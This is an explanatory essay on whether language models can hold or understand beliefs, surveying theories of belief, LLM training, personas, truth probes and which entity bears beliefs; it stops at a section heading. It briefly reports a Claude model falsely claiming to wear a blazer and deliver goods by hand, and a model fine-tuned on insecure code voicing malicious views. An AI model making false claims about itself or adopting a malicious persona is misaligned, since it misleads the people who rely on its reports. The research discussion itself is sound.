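# Can an AI system hold beliefs, understand belief, and reason from human myths?

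## What is a belief, and what are the machines in question?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to continue text by training on a vast amount of mostly human writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on these models, answer questions, correct their users and sometimes state falsehoods. People easily slip into saying that a chatbot thinks the museum opens on Mondays or believes the user is a child. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such descriptions are ever literally true. The training text complicates the dispute because it contains lies, novels, scriptures and honest mistakes as well as facts.

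### Belief and its neighbours

Philosophers use "belief" to mean taking something to be true, without implying faith or doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out that many beliefs are mundane (that one has a head, that a mug is on the desk), and that we can actively think about only a few at a time. An astronomer who believes that the Earth orbits the Sun still believes it when she is asleep.

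A belief is an attitude toward a proposition, which is what a declarative sentence expresses. "The Earth orbits the Sun" and "Die Erde umkreist die Sonne" express the same proposition. People can take different attitudes toward it. An astronomer believes it, most of Copernicus's contemporaries doubted it, and a novelist can imagine a world in which it is false.

Evidence and argument produce beliefs. Beliefs combine with desires to produce action, and they lead to assertions when a person means to be sincere. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, cites research in which smokers' belief that they were getting nicotine reduced their cravings more than the nicotine itself did. Theories of belief disagree about whether playing this causal role is enough for a state to count as a belief.

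Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and the usual way to measure it is with a bet. Suppose the astronomer thinks it three times as likely to be true as false that a faint object orbits a distant star. Her credence is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. For her, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 0.75 × $1 + 0.25 × $0 = $0.75, so she should pay at most $0.75 for it. Credence and outright belief do not always match. Someone may have a credence of 0.9999 that her lottery ticket will lose and still regard the question as open, while believing outright, with a lower credence, that her son is at school.

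On the traditional analysis, knowledge is belief that is also true and justified. Philosophers have been amending that formula since the 1960s, but most still count knowledge as a kind of belief. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) consider it too simple to argue from this that a chatbot has beliefs. The argument is that a chatbot knows the Earth orbits the Sun, and whatever knows something also believes it. But people learn from dictionaries, and they learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, though neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. Similarly, a book containing the sentence "the Earth orbits the Sun" merely stores a claim. A library stores millions of claims without believing any of them. It is not defective for holding both Ptolemy's astronomy and Copernicus's, which contradict each other, but a reader who believed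 both would be inconsistent.

A person can assert something without believing it. An actor playing Galileo declares every evening that the Earth orbits the Sun, and next season, playing an inquisitor, she denies it. The audience cannot tell from either line what she thinks. People also work with claims they do not believe. A teacher may suppose during a proof that the Sun orbits the Earth, to work out what phases Venus would then show. A navigator fixing a ship's position by the stars treats the sky as a sphere turning around the Earth. Philosophers call the navigator's attitude acceptance, which is a decision to proceed as if something were so. Acceptance is more voluntary than belief and more closely tied to a particular task.

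According to Hofweber and colleagues, belief differs from imagination in having a standard of correctness. Someone who believes she is head chef at a French restaurant is mistaken if she isn't, even if the belief makes her more confident, but she can imagine being head chef without making a mistake.

### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the products and passes on a result. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) divide the making of a chatbot into pretraining and post-training.

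In pretraining, developers feed the network text, often trillions of words from websites, books and articles, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually did. Training on "The Earth orbits the Sun" makes "Sun" more likely after the first four words, and training on Ptolemy, who thought the Sun orbited the Earth, makes his words more likely too. The procedure therefore favours true statements only where the text is true. The result is a base model, which continues documents plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions.

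Post-training turns the network into an assistant. Developers train it further on sample conversations, then adjust it using people's rankings of its answers, so that it favours helpful, honest and harmless ones. The most advanced models also learn at this stage to write out working, called a chain of thought, before the answer.

When someone uses the finished model, the weights normally stay fixed. The prompt consists of the user's message, the conversation so far and any standing instructions from the developer. The network turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and revises the list layer by layer, using information from other tokens. The numbers for "it", for example, come to carry information about the noun that "it" stands for. These temporary numbers are called activations, and the network uses them to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software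 then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A reply of a few paragraphs takes hundreds of these steps, and the randomness means the same question can get different answers.

Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to infer that a model believes nothing because it only predicts words. The inference mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does, and it leaves out post-training, which optimises for other things. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a text that begins a worked solution to 347 × 28. To predict the rest accurately, a model needs something like the algorithm for long multiplication. Experiments are needed to find out what else networks have learned from prediction.

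A network's output probabilities are probabilities of words in a context, so they need not be credences. If a network gives "Sun" a probability of, say, 0.98 after "The Earth orbits the", it may look nearly certain about astronomy. Yet the same network should favour "Earth" after "Aristotle held that the Sun orbits the", and this need not reflect any change of opinion about astronomy. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street that credences cannot be derived from output probabilities, because credences apply to propositions and output probabilities apply to tokens. Hofweber and colleagues are more hopeful, and propose an account of a model's strength of belief based on next-token probabilities alone.

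### One network, many speakers

Documents have authors and characters, and a network that predicts documents well has to keep track of them. Marks and colleagues had a base model continue a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A sensible continuation depends on what each wants and on what Linda does not know. A persona here is a character whose voice and outlook the model's text expresses. Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining gives a network a large repertoire of personas and that post-training selects and refines one, the Assistant, the character users normally meet.

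The Assistant character can be detected in a model's activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models answer 240 questions as up to 275 different roles, and averaged the activations for each role. In every model, the roles varied mainly along a line from fantastical or theatrical figures, such as the bard, to roles such as analyst and reviewer, with the default Assistant near the latter end. Models also moved along this line during conversations. They stayed near the Assistant when asked coding and how-to questions, but moved away from it when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked about the model's own workings. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to the Assistant.

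The same network can state in one conversation that the Earth orbits the Sun and deny it in the next while playing Aristotle. "State" and "deny" describe only the output and leave open whether any belief lies behind it. If an astronomer did this just as fluently and with no sign of joking, her colleagues would no longer know what she believed.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for evidence of belief in a model's internal activations as well as in its answers. They gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B 15 historical personas, ten of them real people such as Darwin, and collected false claims that each persona would have endorsed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They then applied a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones by the model's activations. Instructing the model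 to play a persona was enough to make it adopt that identity in every test answer, but the probe found little change in how it represented the truth of the claims. Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers per persona moved the claims by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. When challenged, the fine-tuned model stood by such a claim 14.2% of the time.

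Playing the role seems to have affected the model internally, since falsehoods that the persona would have accepted scored consistently higher on the probe than equally false claims it would have rejected. The model therefore only partly resembles an actor who keeps a settled view while performing. A more intensive form of character training raised the rate of standing firm to 62.3% and the shift on the probe to 0.124. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probe may be tracking something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text, rather than truth itself.

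It is also hard to say what would hold the beliefs. Marks and colleagues think it risky to attribute beliefs to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as one does to David and Linda. This claim is modest because David and Linda do not exist. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) argues that an actor's real intentions explain what her character does on stage, so anyone who calls a model a mere role-player needs to explain what is playing the role.

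Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, holds that users talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory thread of a conversation. He credits this entity with "quasi-beliefs", meaning that its behaviour can be interpreted as belief, whether or not it has real beliefs. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) defends two narrower candidates: the stretch of a conversation during which one persona is active, or the mechanisms in the network that produce that persona's behaviour. The choice of candidate affects which beliefs we attribute, and to what. Suppose the Assistant says early in a chat that the Earth orbits the Sun, then halfway through the persona changes to Aristotle, who says the Sun orbits the Earth. If the believer is the whole conversation, it has either contradicted itself or been pretending for half the time. If each persona is a separate believer, two believers disagree.

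### Three things called myths

People use "myth" for at least three kinds of thing, all common in a model's training text. One is a popular misconception, a false claim that many people believe, such as that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun. Another is a traditional or fictional story, such as the Greek tale of Helios driving the Sun across the sky in a chariot, which may never have been meant as a factual account. A third is a shared convention, such as money. A slip of printed paper is worth ten euros because people collectively accept that it is, and philosophers call this an institutional fact.

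Repeating each of these claims calls for a different assessment. A model that gives the misconception as the explanation of summer has made an error. A model that says Helios drives a chariot is right if it is describing the myth and wrong if it is describing the sky, and only the context shows which. The sentence "this note is worth ten euros" is true, and a system that rejected it along with the Helios story would be rejecting a fact. Human attitudes also vary. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, separates the mundane beliefs that guide people to the light switch from "groupish" ones, which work well if they signal membership of a group, whether or not they are true. His examples of groupish content include the Trinity and the flat Earth.

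The topic raises three questions, which can have different answers. Can a language model have beliefs? Does it understand what belief is, in other people and in itself? What happens to its reasoning when it learns from text that mixes reports of fact with misconceptions, stories and conventions? For example, a program might predict what a mistaken person will do without believing anything itself, and a system that does have beliefs might have absorbed many of them from fiction.

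Much ordinary talk about AI already assumes an answer to whether it has beliefs. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model, put in charge of a vending-machine business, that promised to deliver to a customer by hand and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. Calling this a lie implies that the model believed otherwise, while calling it a delusion implies that it believed what it said. If it believed nothing, the sentence was closer to a misprint. Whether a model has beliefs also affects what kind of trust suits it. People rely on an astronomer's word because they think she is saying what she believes and that her beliefs answer to evidence, but they rely on a reference book because of the people who wrote and checked it. It is unclear which kind of reliance suits a chatbot, and many users already credit chatbots with more than belief. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* cites a survey of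 more than 3,000 people in seventy countries in which about a third reported having at some point believed that their chatbot was conscious or sentient. Belief also matters for explaining what a model does. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if representational states like beliefs do not produce a model's intelligent behaviour, then predicting that behaviour and keeping it safe will need methods very different from the ones people use on each other.

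## Do theories of belief allow a language model to have beliefs?

Philosophers disagree about what makes a state a belief, and most of their answers belong to one of three families. Representationalists look for a certain kind of state inside the believer. Dispositionalists look at how the believer tends to act, think and feel. Interpretationists ask whether attributing beliefs and desires to the believer best explains its behaviour. The choice between these theories rarely matters for people. An astronomer who believes that the Earth orbits the Sun has something in her head that represents the fact, she talks and reasons accordingly, and anyone watching her would credit her with the belief. A language model, however, might meet the requirements of one theory but not another.

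### Belief as an internal representation

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that a system believes a proposition if it has an internal state that represents the proposition and plays the causal role of a belief. For a language model to have beliefs on this view, some of its activations would have to represent propositions and play that role in producing its answers.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) collect the conditions that philosophers have placed on representation and argue that language models meet them. A state must carry information about what it represents, as smoke carries information about fire, and it must influence behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. Structural theories add that relations among the states must mirror relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on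 the ground. Teleosemantic theories require a history of selection. On these theories, a state in a toad's brain represents small, dark, moving objects because toads with such states were better at catching flies.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. Probes could detect from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. This did not show that the network used the information, since a powerful enough probe might have computed the board from traces of the moves. So Li and colleagues edited the activations that seemed to represent a square, and the network's moves changed to match the edited board. As for selection, Goldstein and Levinstein compare training to evolution, because both keep whatever improves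 performance. Mutations are random and training adjustments are not, but they see no reason why this difference should affect what a state represents.

A network could represent the board, or the solar system, and still have no beliefs about it, because beliefs combine with desires to guide action. If a representation of the Earth orbiting the Sun shapes the answer to one wording of a question but not to another, it is doubtful that the representation is a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein accept this as an open problem, but they expect representationalists to make progress because researchers can inspect and alter every number in a network, which they cannot do with a brain. They also treat representation as a matter of degree. A robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions slightly, and a language model meets them much more fully.

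Another difficulty comes from Grace Helton's argument that believers must be able to change their minds. She reasons that anyone who has a belief ought to change it when there is strong evidence against it, and that nobody ought to do something they can't do. A finished model's weights normally stay fixed, so it may seem unable to change its mind. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do learn within a conversation, where a few examples or a correction from the user will change later answers. The model may lose all of this when the conversation ends, but people forget things too.

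The reply succeeds only for some beliefs. Philosophers distinguish occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment, from dispositional ones, which a person has even when asleep. In a model, activations would carry the occurrent beliefs and weights would store the dispositional ones. Only the activations change in response to evidence while someone is using the model. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that, on Helton's view, a model might then have occurrent beliefs and no dispositional ones. This would be strange, because the model would have an opinion about the Earth and the Sun only while the subject was under discussion.

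### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Dispositionalists think that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as a believer does. Internal processes matter only because they produce those dispositions. Schwitzgebel defends a view of this kind in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. He calls it superficialism because it makes belief depend on facts near the surface, not on brain states or low-level architecture. His example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this will say so if asked, refuse to wear them, recoil at the sight of them, and think less of a friend's taste for wearing them. She may keep quiet to spare the friend's feelings, so the dispositions hold only other things being equal. Anyone who robustly has the whole pattern has the belief. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Something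 in the brain makes an extravert outgoing, but being an extravert consists in having the outgoing pattern.

Critics such as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call this dispositional view unscientific, because a science of belief should describe the underlying machinery. Schwitzgebel answers that they have human machinery in mind, and that ruling out beliefs in aliens or AIs just because their machinery differs would end inquiry too early. He imagines two friends, Trina and Jordan, who have the same dispositions but different internal machinery. If Trina "believes" that the dungarees are hideous and Jordan merely "schmelieves" it, he argues, people will want a third word for what the two have in common, and that word will be more useful than either of the others. The argument is most convincing when the dispositions match in every situation. A language model's dispositions may match a person's in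 familiar conversations but diverge in unfamiliar ones, and then knowing the machinery may be the best way to predict where.

The pattern that Schwitzgebel describes includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as revulsion at the dungarees or surprise on learning that they are back in fashion. He therefore cannot say whether a language model believes anything without knowing whether it is conscious. To get round this he defines "belief*", which leaves out the experiences. A model has the belief* that the Earth orbits the Sun if it does the following:

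- It consistently says so when asked directly.
- It often says so when the point bears on something else it is writing.
- It rarely denies it, denies what plainly follows from it, or writes as if it did not know.
- It draws straightforward conclusions from it when they matter to what comes next.
- It keeps these dispositions fairly stable unless it meets new evidence.

Schwitzgebel tested some models in early 2025. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs, sometimes the reverse, and sometimes would not choose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, answered iron. It then correctly worked out that the element's atomic number is 27, wrongly gave iron that number, listed the elements and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Schwitzgebel judged that these models had no beliefs* about such matters, though they probably did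 about widely known facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Several generations of models have followed, and newer ones may well answer the manganese question consistently. The test has to be repeated for each model and each proposition, and Schwitzgebel expects no sharp line between having a belief* and answering inconsistently.

Hofweber and colleagues turn the first of the dispositions on the list into a number. They take the question "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities that the model gives to every way of agreeing ("yes", "sure", "I couldn't agree more"), then do the same for every way of disagreeing. The model's credence in p is the share of agreement in the two together:

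credence in p = P(assent) ÷ (P(assent) + P(dissent))

Suppose that a model assigns a total probability of 0.72 to replies agreeing that the Earth orbits the Sun, 0.08 to replies disagreeing and 0.20 to replies that avoid the question. Its credence is 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9. The calculation excludes evasive replies because they do not show how strongly the model believes the claim. The method fails for a model that has learned to lie, as its authors acknowledge. It also measures only how the model would answer a direct question, so a model could score 0.9 and still fail to use the fact whenever another task depends on it.

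### Belief as the best interpretation

Interpretationists, of whom Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson are the best known, start from the purpose of talk about beliefs, which is to explain and predict what someone does. A system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and they are the best explanation of it. The two come as a package. If an astronomer points her telescope just above the western horizon after sunset, an observer can explain this by her desire to see Venus and her belief that Venus is there, but neither would explain it alone. (Davidson also held that a believer must have the concept of belief, which is a further demand.)

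A language model would therefore need goals and actions as well as answers. One objection is that it can only produce text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some models control robots, including Google's PaLM-E, which could pick out a bag of potato chips on request. They add that a person who could act only by writing could surely still have beliefs. In experiments by Mei and colleagues, GPT models played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. An earlier GPT model offered more as proposer after playing responder, and GPT-4 would accept less as responder after playing proposer.

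Coding agents, which are language models equipped to edit files and run programs, make a better case for belief. They divide a job into steps, write code, run tests and revise the plan when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes the fault is in a certain file and wants the tests to pass. Goldstein and Levinstein still see complications. Users supply the agent's goals, each session begins with no memory of the last, and the philosopher Raphaël Millière has argued that training leaves a model with shallow tendencies that change with the prompt. The source of the goals seems the least serious complication, since employees also pursue goals that other people set. The lack of memory would matter less for an agent that kept notes between sessions.

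Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea of machine belief. A slight change in wording can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing anything. One reply they offer is that each conversation perhaps produces a separate agent, so the one playing chess wants to win while the one writing poetry has no interest in chess. The other is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, could lie behind all the model's outputs, and that a model that contradicts itself is sometimes lying. If a model tells one user that the Earth orbits the Sun and another that it does not, the first reply allows for two agents with opposite beliefs, while the second implies one agent whose answers are a poor guide to what it believes. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the matter open and call for experiments on how stable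 a model's strategies in games are when the prompt changes.

Interpretationism may also be too generous. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that it attributes mental states to artificial systems that do not have them. People already say, for example, that a phone thinks they are in the car park. An interpretationist can answer that there is no need to attribute beliefs to the phone, because a simple account of its location software predicts its behaviour at least as well. No comparably simple account of a language model is available, and knowing all its weights would not help a user guess its next answer. But this reply makes belief depend partly on how little the observer knows, and a representationalist will think that it should not.

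### Quasi-belief

Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing that belief. Chalmers uses the same test to define "quasi-belief", but he doesn't claim that passing it is enough for belief. People who disagree about whether a chatbot believes that the Earth orbits the Sun can therefore agree that it quasi-believes this.

This shows that belief-like descriptions can explain what a model does. If a coding assistant keeps calling Linux libraries in a program meant for Windows, its user can say that it quasi-believes the program will run on Linux, correct it, and expect different code. This doesn't establish whether the assistant has genuine beliefs, internal representations or experiences, and having quasi-beliefs doesn't rule out having real ones. Chalmers describes chatbots as "at least quasi-agents", which leaves open whether they are more.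 One objection is that their behaviour is too erratic to interpret. Chalmers answers that a core of consistency is enough, and that current models have one.

The standard for quasi-belief may be too low, since even ELIZA seems to have some quasi-beliefs. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and turning the user's sentences back into questions. If someone typed that she was unhappy and ELIZA asked how long she had been unhappy, an observer could interpret ELIZA as believing that she was. Chalmers can easily accept this, because ELIZA's quasi-beliefs would be few. A short conversation is enough to expose the script, and an observer can then predict ELIZA's replies better from the script than from any belief. The example is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to infer from quasi-beliefs that a system deserves trust or moral concern. In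 *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) thinks we must eventually determine whether a model has a quasi-belief or an actual belief, and the new term leaves that undecided.

### The sceptics' arguments

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, denies that simple chatbots really believe anything. He does not rely on a particular theory of belief, and he allows that some future system built on a language model might deserve to be called a believer. His argument about the bare network, before anyone builds a chatbot around it, is roughly this:

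1. Nothing counts as a belief about the shared world unless its holder can tell truth from falsehood, which includes revising beliefs in the light of evidence from that world.
2. A bare language model only models which words are likely to follow which. It has no access to the world and no other means of checking its words, such as comparing them with what other speakers say.
3. A bare language model therefore has no beliefs.

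Shanahan illustrates the second premise with three prompts. "The first person to walk on the Moon was" leads to "Neil Armstrong", "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" leads to "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" leads to "little star". Readers take the first as a fact about the world, the second as a fact about a novel and the third as a line from a nursery rhyme, but the network predicts the next words in the same way each time. Shanahan argues that knowing that "Burundi" probably comes next in a sentence about Rwanda's southern neighbour is not the same as knowing where Burundi is. Likewise, knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" is not knowing that twinkle twinkle little, because those words don't state a fact that anyone could know.

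Shanahan thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether a whole chatbot has beliefs, but for a simple question-answering system his answer is still no. When people disagree about what lies south of Rwanda, they can look at a map, ask someone who knows, or argue it out. A system that only answers questions does none of this. He thinks training on human ratings makes little difference, because the result is still a model of how text continues, slightly skewed towards what the raters like.

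The second premise is the weaker one. The nursery rhyme shows that predicting a word does not amount to knowing a fact, but a network might still represent facts to help it predict words, just as it might learn to multiply to predict worked solutions. Shanahan replies that a network's learned mechanisms cannot in themselves be sensitive to truth, because the network has nothing to check its words against. Even if he is right about a bare network, many systems now in use do have something to check against. Shanahan conceded that talk of belief becomes more compelling when a system regularly consults reliable sources and updates itself accordingly. A coding agent that runs a test, sees it fail and revises its account of the fault is checking a claim against something outside itself, although its world is much smaller than the one people share. Shanahan would still urge caution, because talk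 of belief developed among animals with a shared evolutionary history and a shared life. That is a good reason to expect a machine's beliefs to differ from human ones, but it does not show that machines have none.

Hofweber and colleagues set out another argument, which applies even if a network's internal states do represent the world. It builds on the standard of correctness that separates belief from imagination:

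1. A belief is defective if it is false, however useful it may be.
2. The standard of correctness for a network's internal states comes from what the network is supposed to do.
3. A pretrained network is supposed to match the probabilities of words in its training text.
4. None of its internal states is therefore defective simply for being false, and none of them is a belief.

Suppose a network is trained mostly on Ptolemaic astronomy and builds an internal model in which the Sun circles the Earth. This model helps the network predict its training text, so it is not an error by the standard of pretraining. An accurate model of the solar system would also be a means of predicting text, and would be no more a belief than the false one.

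Hofweber and colleagues accept this reasoning for networks that have only been pretrained, but think developers can give internal states a new standard to meet. If raters reward truthful answers during post-training, being truthful becomes part of what those states are for. A camera could have a similar effect by making the states' accuracy depend on what is in front of it. So could pretraining on text chosen for its truth, but not on text that merely happens to be true. They acknowledge a gap between these standards and the truth, since raters reward what they believe, which may be false, and a camera captures only how things look. Rewarding a model when its program passes a test, or when its arithmetic is correct, would seem to narrow the gap, because the reward doesn't depend on a rater's opinion of the answer.

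The second premise also raises a problem for human belief. Natural selection favoured true beliefs only so far as they helped survival and reproduction, yet human beliefs are still defective when they are false. If truth can indirectly become the standard for evolved brains, it might also become the standard for trained networks. The two cases are not quite parallel, because an animal that is wrong about where the predator is may die, whereas pretraining rewards a network for reproducing any misconception that is common enough in its text.

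The last sceptical argument concerns consciousness. If belief consists partly in dispositions to have experiences, and language models have no experiences, then they lack part of what belief is. Schwitzgebel supports the first premise by imagining someone who calls plaid dungarees hideous and never wears them, but who feels secret delight whenever she sees a pair, or experiences only the sound of a trumpet. Most people would hesitate to say that she believes they are hideous. He adds that when people ask what a friend believes, they often want to know what the friend privately thinks and feels as well as what the friend will do.

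This argument does not completely rule out belief in language models. Schwitzgebel concludes that an unconscious system with the right behaviour would be an in-between case, with one important part of belief but not another. Representationalists and interpretationists can reject the first premise. As for the second, Schwitzgebel reports a strong consensus that present systems are not meaningfully conscious, but he expects that consensus to break and doubts that any theory of consciousness will then settle the dispute. He thinks people will start to attribute beliefs to robots anyway. If someone secretly moves the pills that a nursing robot left in a drawer, people will say the robot believes they are still there, since that explains where it looks. He expects that people will eventually stop hearing this as a figure of speech. The meaning of "belief" will then have changed, and those who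 care whether the robot is conscious will need another word.

### Which entity would hold the belief?

A claim that "the model" believes something should specify what holds the belief. Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin compare the candidates in *Where is the Mind?*. The first is the network itself, meaning the abstract function defined by its architecture and weights. The second is a physical instance, which is a piece of hardware running that network. The third is a virtual instance, which is the network as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. The fourth is a thread, which is a series of virtual instances, each taking over the conversation from the one before. Personas are another possibility.

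Chalmers rules out the network because it is abstract, does not change during a conversation, and behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs would fit it. He rules out the hardware because a company may process successive messages of a conversation in New York, Texas and California, while each machine handles many other conversations. That leaves the virtual instance and the thread, which differ when a service switches models mid-conversation, for example from a standard model to one built for longer reasoning. Chalmers prefers the thread because he wants the user to have been talking to one thing throughout.

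Beckmann and Butlin report that Goldstein and Lederman approach the question as interpretationists. On this view, beliefs belong to whatever entity an observer can predict well by attributing to it a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Lederman agree with Chalmers that the network as a whole is not such an entity. They also warn against treating each answer as having its own believer. Such a believer would never contradict itself, but knowing what it believed would not help anyone predict the next answer.

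The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all these candidates. He thinks that nothing psychological lasts from one step of text generation to the next, because only the transcript and a similarity of weights carry over. He therefore considers the impression of a lasting conversational partner an illusion. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* connects the dispute with Derek Parfit's work on personal identity. Parfit held that what matters in a person's survival is overlapping chains of memories, intentions and character traits, whatever causes them. On Parfit's view, the disagreement is about whether a conversation contains such chains.

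Beckmann and Butlin argue that each new word a language model writes depends on the stored results of earlier processing as well as on the transcript. When the network processes a word, it stores numbers that later steps look up and use. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, with 8 channels per layer for looking up these numbers, so the 101st token draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of the content resembles mental states. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. An internal feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude had written any of the second line, and it steered the line towards that ending.

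If the service switched to another model halfway through that line, the new model would receive the words but none of the stored numbers. It would compute its own from the transcript, and those might lead to "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation with two models has two minds in succession, so they prefer the virtual instance to Chalmers's thread. Moving the same model to another server changes less, because the second server usually recomputes the stored numbers from the transcript and they come out almost identical. How much a switch of model destroys depends on what is in the transcript. If the user has written that she is allergic to peanuts, the second model can read that there, but it cannot recover a conclusion that the first had reached and not yet written down.

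Virtual instances also have a weakness as candidates, because a clever prompt can make one behave as if it had acquired a new character. Beckmann and Butlin therefore take seriously the persona-based candidates from the previous section, which are a single persona within one conversation and the mechanisms in the network that produce the persona wherever it appears. They cite evidence that some personas are stable enough to identify. When researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, it also began to express malicious views on unrelated subjects, apparently because the training had moved it along an internal direction associated with an "evil" character. Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction marking claims as true or false also changed with the persona. This supports treating the persona as the believer, but the truth probe's output hardly changed in Sturgeon and colleagues'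 role-play experiments, which is evidence against doing so.

Different beliefs may have different bearers. If a user mentions her allergy, the model has that information only in that conversation, so the natural bearer of the belief is the conversation or the virtual instance. The information that the Earth orbits the Sun is in the weights and available in every conversation, so the network, or the Assistant persona wherever it appears, is a more plausible bearer than any single conversation. Beckmann and Butlin think it is possible that no single solution is clearly correct.

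The table sets out the verdicts and what each depends on.

| Theory or argument | What belief requires | Verdict on language models | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | An internal state that represents the proposition and plays the role of a belief | Open. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence of representation, less of the role | Whether the representations guide behaviour steadily across prompts |
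| Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism | Dispositions to act, reason and have experiences as a believer does | In-between cases at best, if models are not conscious | Whether models have experiences |
| Schwitzgebel's belief* | The same pattern without the experiences | Probably yes for common knowledge; not in general for models of early 2025 | How stable a given model is on a given proposition |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that beliefs and desires explain best | Open, with a better case for agents than for plain chatbots | Whether stable goals lie behind the outputs, and which entity has them |
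| Chalmers's quasi-belief | Nothing about genuine belief; quasi-belief requires only behaviour that can be interpreted as belief | Yes, for many propositions | Whether there is a consistent core of behaviour |
| Shanahan's objection | An ability to check claims against a shared world and revise them | No for bare networks and simple chatbots; more plausible for systems that consult sources | How far the whole system seeks evidence and responds to it |
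| The truth-aim argument | States that are defective if false | No after pretraining alone; possibly yes after training for truthfulness, as Hofweber and colleagues argue | Whether such training gives internal states a new standard |

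## Does anything inside a model work as a belief?

On the representationalist view, a model believes a proposition only if some internal state represents that proposition and guides what the model does. Asking the model does not reveal whether it has such a state, since its answer may be wrong or insincere. Offering it bets does not work either because, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, a model cannot collect its winnings and might not care about money. But researchers can inspect and alter a network's activations, so many have looked there for a pattern that separates what a model takes to be true from what it takes to be false.

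### How a probe for truth works

The usual tool is a classifier called a linear probe. Researchers collect statements they can confidently label as true (1) or false (0). They run each statement through the model and record the activations at its last token in a chosen layer. They use the last token because information in these networks flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "The Earth orbits the Sun", only the activations for "Sun" can draw on the whole sentence. The probe receives these activations, not the sentence.

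Let h stand for the list of activations. The probe has a weight for each activation, and these weights form a vector, w. It also has one further number, b, called the bias. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products, which gives w·h. It then adds b and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

A score above 0.5 counts as "true". Training adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible, and researchers then test the probe on new statements. The vector w defines a direction in the space of possible activations, and a statement's score depends only on how far its activations lie along that direction. If the direction separates true statements from false ones, researchers call it a truth direction.

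A real model has thousands of activations per token in each layer, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that true statements such as "The Earth orbits the Sun" produce h = (2, 1) on average, and false ones such as "The Earth orbits Jupiter" produce h = (0, 0). A simple choice for w is the difference between the two averages, which is (2, 1). Setting b to −2.5 puts the dividing line halfway between them. The scores are then:

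- "The Earth orbits the Sun": sigmoid(2 × 2 + 1 × 1 − 2.5) = sigmoid(2.5) ≈ 0.92
- "The Earth orbits Jupiter": sigmoid(2 × 0 + 1 × 0 − 2.5) = sigmoid(−2.5) ≈ 0.08

The probe gets both right, but it may have done so by picking up something that merely accompanies truth in these sentences.

### Early probes and why they failed

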